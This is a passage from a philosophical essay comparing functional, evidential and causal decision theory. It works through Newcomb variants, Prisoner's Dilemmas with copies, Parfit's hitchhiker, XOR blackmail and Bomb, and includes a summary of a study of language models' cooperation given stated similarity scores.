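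He also imagines a long series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor reasoning about the agent. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end. Somewhere in between, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

FDT handles the case with the second person well. He reports whether S is present, and he would give the same report whatever the agent's decision procedure recommended. An agent who follows FDT can therefore take both boxes whether or not he is involved. On this view, the forecast matters to her choice only if it would change with her procedure's output, and having a person read the lesion does not make the forecast depend on that output.

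This answer requires FDT to recommend two-boxing against most realistic predictors. Abram Demski, a researcher commenting on MacAskill's essay, suggested accepting this. MacAskill replied that accepting it removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor had run a simulation. This is a problem for anyone who adopted FDT because one-boxing seemed right in general, but it matters less to someone who adopted it because of copies and simulations, where the agent's reasoning occurs twice.

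The gradual series needs a different reply. Any theory that compares expected values has a point at which a tiny change reverses its advice. EDT recommends two boxes when *R* is 0.5004 and one box when it is 0.5006, and nobody counts that against it, since the two acts are almost equally good at that point. FDT could be defended in the same way if dependence came in degrees. Let *d* be how much the chance of a full box would rise if the agent's procedure recommended one box instead of two. One-boxing is better when 1,000,000*d* exceeds 1,000, so FDT's advice would change at *d* = 0.001, where her choice hardly matters.

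Neal's causal argument can handle the series, because the agent should gradually lower her probability of being the model as the predictor's model of her gets cruder. CDT's advice changes when that probability falls below 1/1,001, and by then the two acts have nearly the same expected value. There may be no sharp line between conscious and unconscious models, but she can be uncertain where a given model falls.

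FDT can't yet use this reply, because its inventors have no account of how to measure *d*. MacAskill thinks there is a more basic difficulty. He describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours would leave it out. The two calculators are running different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if it has the opposite meaning there. MacAskill holds that nothing about the machines determines which interpretation is correct. So even when a predictor simulates the agent, whether it ran *her* algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of how to interpret the outputs.

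A defender of FDT might reply that the notation doesn't matter, because anyone who knows how to translate it can work out one calculator's answer from the other's. But being able to infer one thing from another is exactly what EDT relies on, and it would make the lesion relevant too. FDT needs a kind of dependence that is stronger than evidence and doesn't require causation. Unless someone can say what that is, MacAskill's series remains a serious objection. The argument from self-locating uncertainty avoids it because it uses only ordinary causation. (Some defenders of FDT appeal to the same uncertainty in Bomb, another of MacAskill's cases, where the agent already knows what the simulation chose.)

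### What the appeal of one-boxing supports

One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is almost perfect, and defenders of EDT often use such cases. Neal argues that these cases don't support EDT. If near-perfect prediction is conceivable only with a simulation, and CDT also recommends one box when there is a simulation, then both theories recommend the popular choice. The theories disagree only when the predictor is less accurate and relies on statistics, and Neal thinks a careful reader will take both boxes in those cases.

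Few people who take one box do so because they think they might be a simulation. Neal complains that philosophers overlooked the idea. Many of Naito and Shirado's participants, who had no reason to suspect a simulation, took one box against an AI they thought only moderately accurate. MacAskill therefore seems to be right that one-boxing's appeal has little to do with how the predictor works.

This doesn't defeat Neal's inference, because a verdict can't favour EDT over CDT if both theories recommend it, whatever people's reasons for accepting it. An evidentialist who used the same rule to defend EDT in the smoking lesion case can't reject it here.

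However, the inference is only as strong as the claim that near-perfect accuracy needs a conscious simulation. A predictor might not need one for the committed one-boxer who gives herself away in a short interview. If she still ought to take one box while certain that she is real, her case would support EDT, and defenders of CDT would have to explain why that verdict is mistaken. Neal would say that she should take both boxes, but he would then be relying on his causal intuition about statistical predictors, which evidentialists reject.

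## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself

A simulation of the agent matters in Newcomb's problem only because it determines what goes into the box. If the second agent is instead real, faces the same choice and wants money for itself, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, the police hold two prisoners separately and ask each to confess. If both confess, they get nine years each, and if neither does, one year each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is the dominant option for each, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

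### Lewis's version

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) replaces the prison terms with Newcomb's prizes. Each player may take $1,000 or leave it, and receives $1,000,000 only if the *other* player leaves his thousand. Leaving the money is cooperating and taking it is defecting. A player wins $1,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,000 if both defect, $1,001,000 if only he defects, and nothing if only he cooperates.

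| | The other leaves his $1,000 | The other takes his $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves her $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes her $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis argued that the remaining differences don't matter. The forecast doesn't have to precede the choice, since the early date only ensures that the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process whose result *could* support a prediction, such as having a replica of the agent face the same choice. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it could be a poor one. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is another person in the same position. Lewis concluded that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by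 side, one for each player.

Let *r* be the probability that the other player chooses as she does, given her choice. This replaces the predictor's accuracy in the calculation, so EDT recommends leaving the money if *r* is more than 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. A predictor can arrange to be equally accurate about both choices, but a fellow prisoner can't, so Lewis used the average of two probabilities: that the other leaves the money if she does, and that he takes it if she does. The two can differ widely. In Neal's example they are 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.55. EDT values leaving the money at $200,000 and taking it at $101,000, so it recommends leaving it, even though she then gives up a certain $1,000 and has an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. Neal suspects that people who favour EDT would be more willing to do this in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in Newcomb's problem.

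Lewis would take the thousand, no matter how alike the players were or how sure they were of choosing alike. Neither player's choice affects the other's, so each is $1,000 better off taking the money. Lewis called this "ratting" because he considered it rational. Because Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life, he also used their equivalence to Newcomb's problem to answer people who refuse to learn anything from such "goofball cases".

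Real dilemmas are less useful for testing intuitions than they may seem. Neal's version is a pure case only if the players care about nothing but money, will never meet again, can't retaliate and have no reputation to protect. These conditions usually fail between people who know each other, and a causal decision theorist may then have good reason to cooperate.

### Objections to the equivalence

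José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that a Prisoner's Dilemma can't also be a Newcomb problem. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) sets out his reasoning. The agent can treat the other player's choice as a prediction of her own only if she is highly confident that they are alike. But then she can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and if she thinks two of the four outcomes are practically impossible, she doesn't believe she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

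Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. At *r* = 0.5005, all four outcomes can still be possible, and EDT and CDT begin to disagree. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also sides with Lewis against Bermúdez. Their side seems right, and Bermúdez's objection proves little even for exact copies. An infallible predictor removes two of the four outcomes from Newcomb's problem in the same way, so the missing outcomes can't distinguish the two problems.

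Bermúdez later added that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a game between two choosers, whereas Newcomb's problem has only one, because the predictor has no preferences and only responds to the player. Badici answers that the predictor could have predicted otherwise and presumably prefers to be right. This isn't very convincing, since the predictor could be a machine with no preferences. Neal answers more simply that the dispute is about terminology. Whatever we call the two problems, the prisoner still has to decide, and EDT and CDT still recommend different choices.

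Howard Sobel raised a narrower objection in 1985. An agent might be almost certain that she will leave the money and, for unrelated reasons, almost certain that the other player will too. She then expects their choices to match, but she would still expect him to leave the money if she took it. Her choice is no evidence about his, so EDT recommends taking the money. Levi found the same ambiguity in the predictor's accuracy, and defining *r* as a probability *given her choice* removes it here too. Sobel's example therefore doesn't refute Lewis, but it is a useful warning about copies. EDT's recommendation depends on whether the other player would probably choose differently given that she did, and a long record of agreement doesn't establish that.

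### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, defended cooperation in *Scientific American* in 1983, using an idea he called superrationality. A superrational player assumes that the other players are also superrational and that they will all reach the same answer, as good mathematicians would. She therefore compares only the outcomes in which everybody does the same thing. In Lewis's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both leave the thousand and $1,000 if both take it, so she leaves it. She takes it if she knows that her opponent reasons in the ordinary self-interested way.

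The shared answer may be to randomise. In one of Hofstadter's examples, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to any of 20 people who sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. If they all send one, nobody wins. Superrational players each roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up, so the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 percent. The rolls must be independent, because 20 exact copies who saw identical rolls would all send telegrams or all stay silent.

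A causal decision theorist can accept that perfectly rational players will reach the same answer. She thinks that both will take the thousand, and that each can work out that the other will do so. The symmetry rules out the outcomes in which the players differ, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining two is rational. Hofstadter gets cooperation by treating the common answer as still open and choosing the better one. He doesn't think that one player influences the other, only that the same logic leads both to the same answer. But a causal decision theorist will say that each player is choosing only for herself, and that the answer she would like both to reach is irrelevant.

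The players' choices can match even if the players are not rational. Lewis noted that two people might be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality. The evidential argument for cooperating works just as well for them, but Hofstadter's argument does not, because it relies on all good reasoners finding the correct answer.

### Why an exact copy seems different

In 1969, Nozick described a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. *Can you control the past*, a 2021 essay, replaces the twins with exact copies. In its version, you are a deterministic AI system that cares only about getting money for itself. The authorities make an exact copy of you, move it far away, and show both of you the same simulated room. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. Whatever you do, your copy does too, so you will both get a million or both get a thousand.

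Many people, including some who would smoke in the lesion case, find it obvious that you should send the million. Leslie (1991) thought much the same about an exact double in the other half of the universe. To get a bird killed there, he would only have to throw a stone here at the right moment. He called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it isn't causation, but considered it just as good for getting things done. He complained that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points.

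The simplest reason for treating the copy this way is correlation, but the lesion is correlated with smoking too. An evidentialist therefore has to explain why correlation matters in one case and not in the other. She can appeal to the tickle defence, but if it works for the smoker, it may also work for the copy. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* considers van Fraassen's version of the twin case. On Eells's account, a prisoner who is aware of his beliefs, desires and deliberation learns nothing more about his twin from his own choice, so EDT recommends taking the thousand.

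Ahmed answered this in a passage that Neal quotes. The players may share a chancy process of *deliberation*. An agent who knows her desires and her inclination halfway through still doesn't know how the process will end, and she can find out only by deciding. This reply is especially strong for an exact copy, because if she changes her mind at the last moment, so does the copy. EDT can therefore recommend both smoking and cooperating with a copy, and people who accept both verdicts aren't necessarily inconsistent.

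FDT gives the same two verdicts, but it does so because the copy runs the agent's decision procedure and the lesion doesn't. *Notes on Can you control the past* adds that the players need to share only the procedure that makes this decision, which is much smaller than a whole mind. Two agents might draw different pictures on the whiteboard and still be certain to make the same choice about the money.

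Logical dependence is hard to define exactly, however, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly a simple version can go wrong. In its example, a program can take $5 or $10 and receives whatever it takes. It looks for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, and takes the $10 if it can't find one. Given enough time, it finds a proof that taking $10 would pay nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program never takes the $10, and in logic anything follows from a false assumption. A program that tries to prove what would happen if it sent its copy a million dollars could make the same mistake. FDT needs a way to accept "if I sent it, my copy would too" while excluding useless proofs of this kind.

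A third explanation is that there are not really two decision-makers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one should act as though it were controlling both. They say the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". If the agent includes both robots, her decision causes both transfers, and even CDT recommends sending the money. Neal similarly asks whether a program running on two computers in identical artificial surroundings produces two conscious beings or one. If it produces two, he asks, does a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also produce two? It would be odd to say that the duplicate circuits in such a machine were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

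If the copies are one agent, it is hard to see why that agent should want money in one place and not care about it in the other. The story in *Can you control the past* specifies that you don't care about your copies. Readers who think of the copy as themselves may find this hard to remember, and a little concern for the copy is enough to change what CDT recommends. If a dollar for the copy is worth *w* dollars to the agent, CDT recommends leaving the thousand dollars when *w* is more than 1/1000, the same threshold as for a simulation's concern for the original.

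Changing the prizes would help separate this concern from the other reasons. Suppose taking the money pays $900,000 instead of $1,000, and leaving it still gives the other player $1,000,000. If both exact copies leave the money, each gets $1,000,000, and if both take it, each gets $900,000. EDT and FDT still recommend leaving it. CDT now recommends leaving it only if *w* is more than 0.9, far more than a vague fellow feeling would amount to. If people's confidence disappeared at these prizes, that would suggest the original verdict depended on generosity, or on a faint suspicion that one's choice influences the copy. If their confidence survived, its significance would still depend on the kind of intuition behind it, since *How to not do decision theory backwards* distinguishes intuitions used as predictors from those that express norms.

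Uncertainty about which copy it is doesn't give a selfish causal decision theorist a reason to leave the thousand either. It did in Neal's simulation case because the original and the simulation both wanted the original to be rich. Here each copy wants money for itself, and taking the thousand makes the agent $1,000 richer whichever copy it is.

### Neal's case for defecting

In Neal's version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payment, a rule change lets each replace the payment she authorised with $1,000 to herself. Both are about to flee to different countries, and neither cares what happens to the other. Neal warns that the words "cooperate" and "defect" have moral overtones that don't belong in a story about such people.

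He agrees with Lewis and Ahmed that EDT and CDT conflict here, but thinks the case is closer to his impersonal problem, with its single prediction for everyone, than to Newcomb's. If Sue's choice is some guide to what Alice will do, it is just as good a guide to what Mary or any other embezzler of the same type will do, so Sue isn't a model of Alice in particular. Alice's choice is evidence about Sue only because it is evidence about *q*, the unknown share of such people who would cooperate.

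Very weak evidence is enough for EDT. Suppose that what Alice knows about *q* is equivalent to having watched 2*a* embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. She starts with a probability of 1/2 that Sue will cooperate. If Alice cooperates, this is like seeing one more cooperator, so the probability becomes

$$\frac{a+1}{2a+1} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4a+2}$$

It falls by the same amount if she defects. EDT recommends cooperating if the change is more than 0.0005, which it is unless she already has evidence equivalent to about 1,000 earlier cases.

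As in the impersonal problem, cooperators from a single population end up with $1,000 less on average than defectors. They can end up with more only if there are several groups with different values of *q* and people are paired within their own group. Neal would still defect, because a person's decision about the money doesn't determine which group she belongs to. He attributes any remaining discomfort to a moral intuition against the story's "psychopathic" assumptions.

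This is a good argument that Alice and Sue are in something like the impersonal problem, and anyone who takes both boxes in that problem should defect in this one. But the argument doesn't extend to exact copies. A copy of Alice is a much better guide to Alice than to Mary, so the "prediction" is individual rather than impersonal. The comparison of winnings also changes if everyone plays against her own exact copy. No cooperator then meets a defector, so all the cooperators get $1,000,000 and all the defectors get $1,000.

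Neal would have to rely on Lewis's argument that the agent gets $1,000 more whatever the copy does to defend defecting against an exact copy. That argument compares what happens with an outcome in which the copies choose differently, which can't occur if both are deterministic and have the same inputs. Causal decision theorists can consistently reply that their theory always holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause. But this is harder to accept for an exact copy than for a clerk with library records, whose forecast might have been wrong.

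### A copy that is only similar

Few people will ever meet an exact copy of themselves, so it matters how much of the verdict survives when the resemblance is partial. Suppose that the other player follows the agent's choice with probability *s*, and otherwise decides independently and leaves the money with probability *p*. Under EDT, the gain from leaving it is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,[s+(1-s)p] - \big(1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000(1-s)p\big) = 1{,}000{,}000\,s - 1{,}000$$

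The value of *p* cancels out, and EDT recommends leaving the money if *s* is more than 0.001. This agrees with Lewis's threshold, because the average probability of a match is (1 + *s*)/2, or 0.5005 when *s* is 0.001. EDT can therefore recommend leaving the money even when the other player is far from an exact copy.

The threshold is low because of the size of the prizes. Badici gives an example in which the opaque box may hold $1,100 and the transparent one holds $1,000. The average match probability then has to exceed about 0.9545, so a moderately similar partner is no reason to cooperate. With Lewis's prizes, it would be natural for an evidentialist to feel less strongly about a partial copy, since her expected gain falls steadily as *s* does. But someone who would leave the $1,000 when playing against an exact copy and take it when *s* is 0.6 isn't following EDT, because by EDT's calculation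 the expected gain from leaving it is still $599,000.

Logical linkage doesn't fade so smoothly. Two programs that differ only in one reversed comparison may always make opposite choices, and two very different programs may share the few lines that determine the choice in this dilemma. Overall resemblance is therefore a poor measure of the dependence that matters in FDT, and MacAskill's series of cases showed that FDT has no agreed way to measure partial dependence. The idea of one decision-maker in two places handles partial similarity even worse, since a sister who agrees with you about most things is clearly someone else.

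### Language models and similarity scores

Partial copies matter in practice for AI systems, since many agents run on the same model or on models with similar training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models respond when told how similar their opponent is to them. Each model played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and was told to maximise its own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0.

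Kundu and colleagues told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. An earlier version of the prompt included only "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models interpreted in at least three ways. Each decision was sampled ten times, so the individual percentages they report are rough. In a comparison condition with no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

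| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from none to full, becoming complete between 60 and 80 percent similarity |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70 percent at 80 percent similarity, then fell to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

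The six models in the first row behaved roughly as EDT recommends. With these payoffs, cooperating with a partial copy gains 2*s* − 1, so an evidential agent should switch to cooperating at 50 percent similarity. Some of the models' written reasoning derives this threshold explicitly. When Kundu and colleagues told Gemini to reason at greater length, its switch became very sharp. When they raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation, which lowers the threshold, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at lower similarity. Their reasoning mostly appealed to their own points and seldom to the joint total, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of generosity.

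At 100 percent similarity, one of Claude Haiku's explanations for defecting was the causal reply to Hofstadter, which makes its fall to zero look less strange. The reply is that both players reason identically and defecting is dominant for both, so both will defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way. At 80 percent, Claude Haiku sometimes gave this argument and sometimes calculated that cooperating had the higher expected value. Kimi also gave mixed answers at exactly 50 percent, where cooperating and defecting have equal expected value. One sample cooperated because similarity made mutual cooperation attainable, and another defected because defecting was dominant and seemed safer.

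Other results are difficult to justify under any decision theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt described how *different* the players were, with the percentages reversed to match, Claude defected throughout and Gemma cooperated only at 0 percent difference. Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence about what an opponent will do, so EDT gives no reason to cooperate because of it. Gemini and Claude still responded to it. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

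In a later part of the study, the similarity scores came from the models' answers to questions. The models agreed so little on a very hard academic exam that they nearly always defected when given that score. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests led them to cooperate much more, and they obtained about 72 percent of the possible gain over mutual defection. Models that judged the similarity themselves, after reading the other's reasoning, often rated it much higher than their agreement on the exam would suggest. A model can therefore be wrong about how similar the other model is, and the evidential argument depends on that similarity.

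The experiments show that a similarity score can make many models cooperate, but not that cooperating is rational. Some models respond to the label itself, not only to any evidence behind it. As Kundu and colleagues acknowledge, a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the score. Pairs that cooperate earn more, but Lewis, who defended defecting, already granted that people who decline the thousand will probably get their million if their partner is like-minded.

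Treating the models' answers as votes wouldn't help either, because the models have presumably learned from many of the same texts, including arguments about this problem. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. Most human decision theorists lean towards CDT, and the agreement within each group may come from what its members were taught.

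## Cases where the agent already sees what was predicted

In every case so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor forecast or what her copy will do. EDT and CDT can disagree because her choice is evidence about something she doesn't know. If she can see the result of the forecast, her choice usually gives her no further evidence about it, and the two theories then recommend the same act. FDT often recommends a different one, and its critics think some of these recommendations are enough to refute it.

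### Transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full.

The most common view is that she should take both. Under CDT, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large box is worth $1,000,000. The figures are the same under EDT, because she can see the million, so its probability is 1 whatever she does. FDT recommends taking only the large box.

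The reason for the difference is that a follower of CDT or EDT first updates, meaning that she revises her probabilities to fit what she sees, and only then compares her options. A follower of FDT treats what she sees as an input to her decision procedure. She asks which output for that input would have the best results, counting all the ways things could have gone. If her procedure's output on seeing two full boxes were "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the large box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent would take both boxes if she saw that the large one was empty. The expected values under FDT are then

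$$\text{leave the } \$1{,}000:\quad 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

$$\text{take both}:\quad 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

So she leaves the $1,000. Oddly, she is looking at a million dollars, yet in the second line she gives most of the weight to a situation where it isn't there.

Neal points out that some ways of choosing make an accurate prediction impossible when the agent can see the boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if she forecasts one-boxing. An agent who plans to take both boxes if the large one is full, and only the large one if it is empty, will do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts. An agent with the reverse plan would make either forecast true, so the predictor would have no way to choose between them. Drescher's version avoids both problems, because the predictor forecasts only what the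 agent would do on seeing two full boxes. But if the large box is empty, nobody finds out whether that forecast was right. A record of past players therefore can't establish the predictor's accuracy as directly as it can in the standard problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. First, people who leave it tend to get rich. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, which is a strange thing for a rational person to want. Third, followers of both CDT and EDT would commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 if they could, so it should also be rational to act as if they had. A causal decision theorist can accept this last premise and reject the conclusion, because committing in advance makes the predictor fill the box, whereas leaving the $1,000 afterwards only loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists,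 including Joyce, accept that rational plans can be inconsistent over time in this way.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

People often reach the opposite verdict in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. She is now safe in the city. Should she pay?

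Under CDT she shouldn't pay, because paying gets her nothing more. Under EDT she shouldn't either, since she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee in the desert that she will reason like this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. An FDT agent pays. Someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and someone who wouldn't has an expected loss of $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as between the two options with transparent boxes.

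Many people would pay the driver but also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute these opposite verdicts to vivid detail and moral overtones, and they conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

The hitchhiker made a promise that the driver relied on, whereas nobody made a promise about the boxes. This moral difference probably matters more than the vivid details, and a person can pay a debt and keep money she owes to nobody without being inconsistent.

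*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a third case with the same structure but no promise. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes you only if she forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9 percent of the time. You value being awake very highly, and the thirty years are now up. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, for the same reason it recommends paying the driver. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, since you are already awake.

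If people would pay the driver but keep the leg, their verdict on the hitchhiker case is weak evidence for FDT. But losing a leg is much worse than losing $1,000, so a fairer comparison would have you burn $1,000 after thirty years. Anyone who would pay the driver but not burn the money is probably paying because of the promise.

### A letter about termites

Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a case called XOR blackmail to argue against EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The case is named after the logical operation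 XOR, which means "exactly one of". The agent has received the letter, which explains all this.

Given the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites, and refusing would mean that she has them. Under EDT, paying therefore costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying only affects when she gets the letter, not whether she has termites. People who would pay receive the letter when their houses are sound, and people who would refuse receive it when their houses are infested. Both groups have termites equally often, but only the first sends money to the predictor.

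CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. If *t* is the probability of termites, the expected losses, judged before any letter arrives, are

$$\text{would pay}:\ 1{,}000{,}000\,t + 1{,}000\,(1-t) \qquad \text{would refuse}:\ 1{,}000{,}000\,t$$

(Levinstein and Soares also charge the payer $1,000 when she has termites, although she would then get no letter. This doesn't affect their conclusion.)

The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the EDT agent pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly, because the correlation comes from the rule for sending the letter. This makes the case a better test than the smoking lesion. It also has an advantage over transparent boxes, because refusing to pay is better whether one judges the act after the letter arrives or the general practice beforehand. Levinstein and Soares still expect some readers to be tempted to pay.

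The case doesn't refute every theory that relies on evidence. An agent could use EDT to choose a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation she might see, and judge it by her probabilities before the letter came. She would then refuse to pay, because under those probabilities her policy is no evidence about termites. She would also pay the driver and leave the $1,000 in the transparent box. Whether to update on what one sees is therefore a separate question from whether to count causes, evidence or logical dependence, and these cases mostly test updating.

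### Bomb

The best-known case against FDT comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast your choice by simulating you. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and nothing there if she forecast Left. Her forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left you a note in which she explains that she forecast Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you enjoy your life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

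CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left. Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. Someone whose policy is to take Left meets a bomb only if the predictor fails, so the expected costs are

$$\text{Left}:\ 10^{-24} \times D \qquad \text{Right}:\ \$100$$

Left has the lower expected cost unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. If *D* is $10 billion, a policy of taking Left costs a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average.

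MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would lead to, should choose the act with the best outcome. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it. He adds that a similar principle would cover near-certainty, in case someone objects that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world.

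FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs when the agent pays the driver or leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. Bomb differs only in how much the agent loses. So anyone who thinks that paying the driver is rational, not merely decent, even for a purely selfish person has already rejected the principle and can't use it against FDT in Bomb.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post asked why an FDT agent couldn't just take Left whenever she doesn't see a bomb there, and Right when she does. If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note, this policy leads to a forecast of Right, so the agent finds a bomb and pays $100 nearly every time. To keep the bomb out of Left, she must be willing to take Left even when she sees a bomb there.

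### Whether she might be the simulation

The 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the agent knowingly burns to death. The predictor ran a simulation, and the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real agent $100.

The post compares this to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box has an expected value of $4,950, and it makes no sense to ask what you should do if the coin landed tails, because you can't tell how it landed. On this view, asking what to do given that the bomb is real is the same mistake.

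Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (a close relative of FDT), asked in a comment on MacAskill's essay what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left. In that case, an agent who sees a bomb knows she is real and the predictor has made a mistake, so even an updateless agent should take Right. The reply can work only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

Even if the agent might be the simulation, CDT gives no definite answer, because it recommends whatever she already expects to do. Suppose the simulation cares as much about the real person as about itself. An agent who expects to take Right knows that her real self will see a bomb too, so she is equally likely to be either one. Taking Left then has a 1/2 chance of killing her and a 1/2 chance of saving her real self $100, so CDT recommends Right. An agent who expects to take Left knows that her real self would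 hardly ever see a bomb. Since she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation, and CDT recommends Left. EDT recommends Left whatever she expects, because taking Left is evidence that she is the simulation. MacAskill's claim that EDT favours Right therefore assumes that she knows she is real.

Bentham's Bulldog raises the same two objections that Neal's argument faced, which are whether the simulation is conscious and whether it cares about the real person. One LessWrong reply to the first is that if the agent can use her consciousness to tell herself apart from the simulation, this difference can affect her choice, and the simulation will then predict her badly. The objection about selfishness is harder to answer. Wei Dai concedes that a person who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, should take Right, because the simulation gains nothing from either choice.

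A commenter on the 2025 post found a more basic problem. If the predictor analyses your brain without simulating you, you have no special reason to think you might be a simulation, but FDT still recommends Left. So uncertainty about whether you are a simulation can't be what justifies FDT's advice, although it may make that advice easier to accept in MacAskill's version.

### Judging the choice before the facts are known

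Abram Demski replies to MacAskill without appealing to simulation. He says we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the case, before the agent sees anything. By that standard, Left does better than Right with odds of a trillion trillion to one. Complaining that Left led to the bomb is like making an excellent bet, losing, and then calling the bet irrational.

The comparison is unfair to MacAskill in one respect, because the gambler can't take back her bet after the dice have landed, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right. A closer comparison would be a gambler who sees that she has lost but can still withdraw most of her stake. Hardly anyone would tell her to leave it there because the bet was a good one. Demski would answer that if she were going to withdraw it, the casino would have foreseen this and never offered her such good odds. That is a good reason to want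 to be someone who wouldn't withdraw, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to leave the money there now.

MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities gives absurd advice in ordinary life. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, avocado is the better choice. Demski correctly replies that we should judge policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy even by the earlier probabilities. In ordinary cases, the best policy is to use what you have learned. It differs from updating only when someone's treatment of you depends on what you would do in situations that may never arise.

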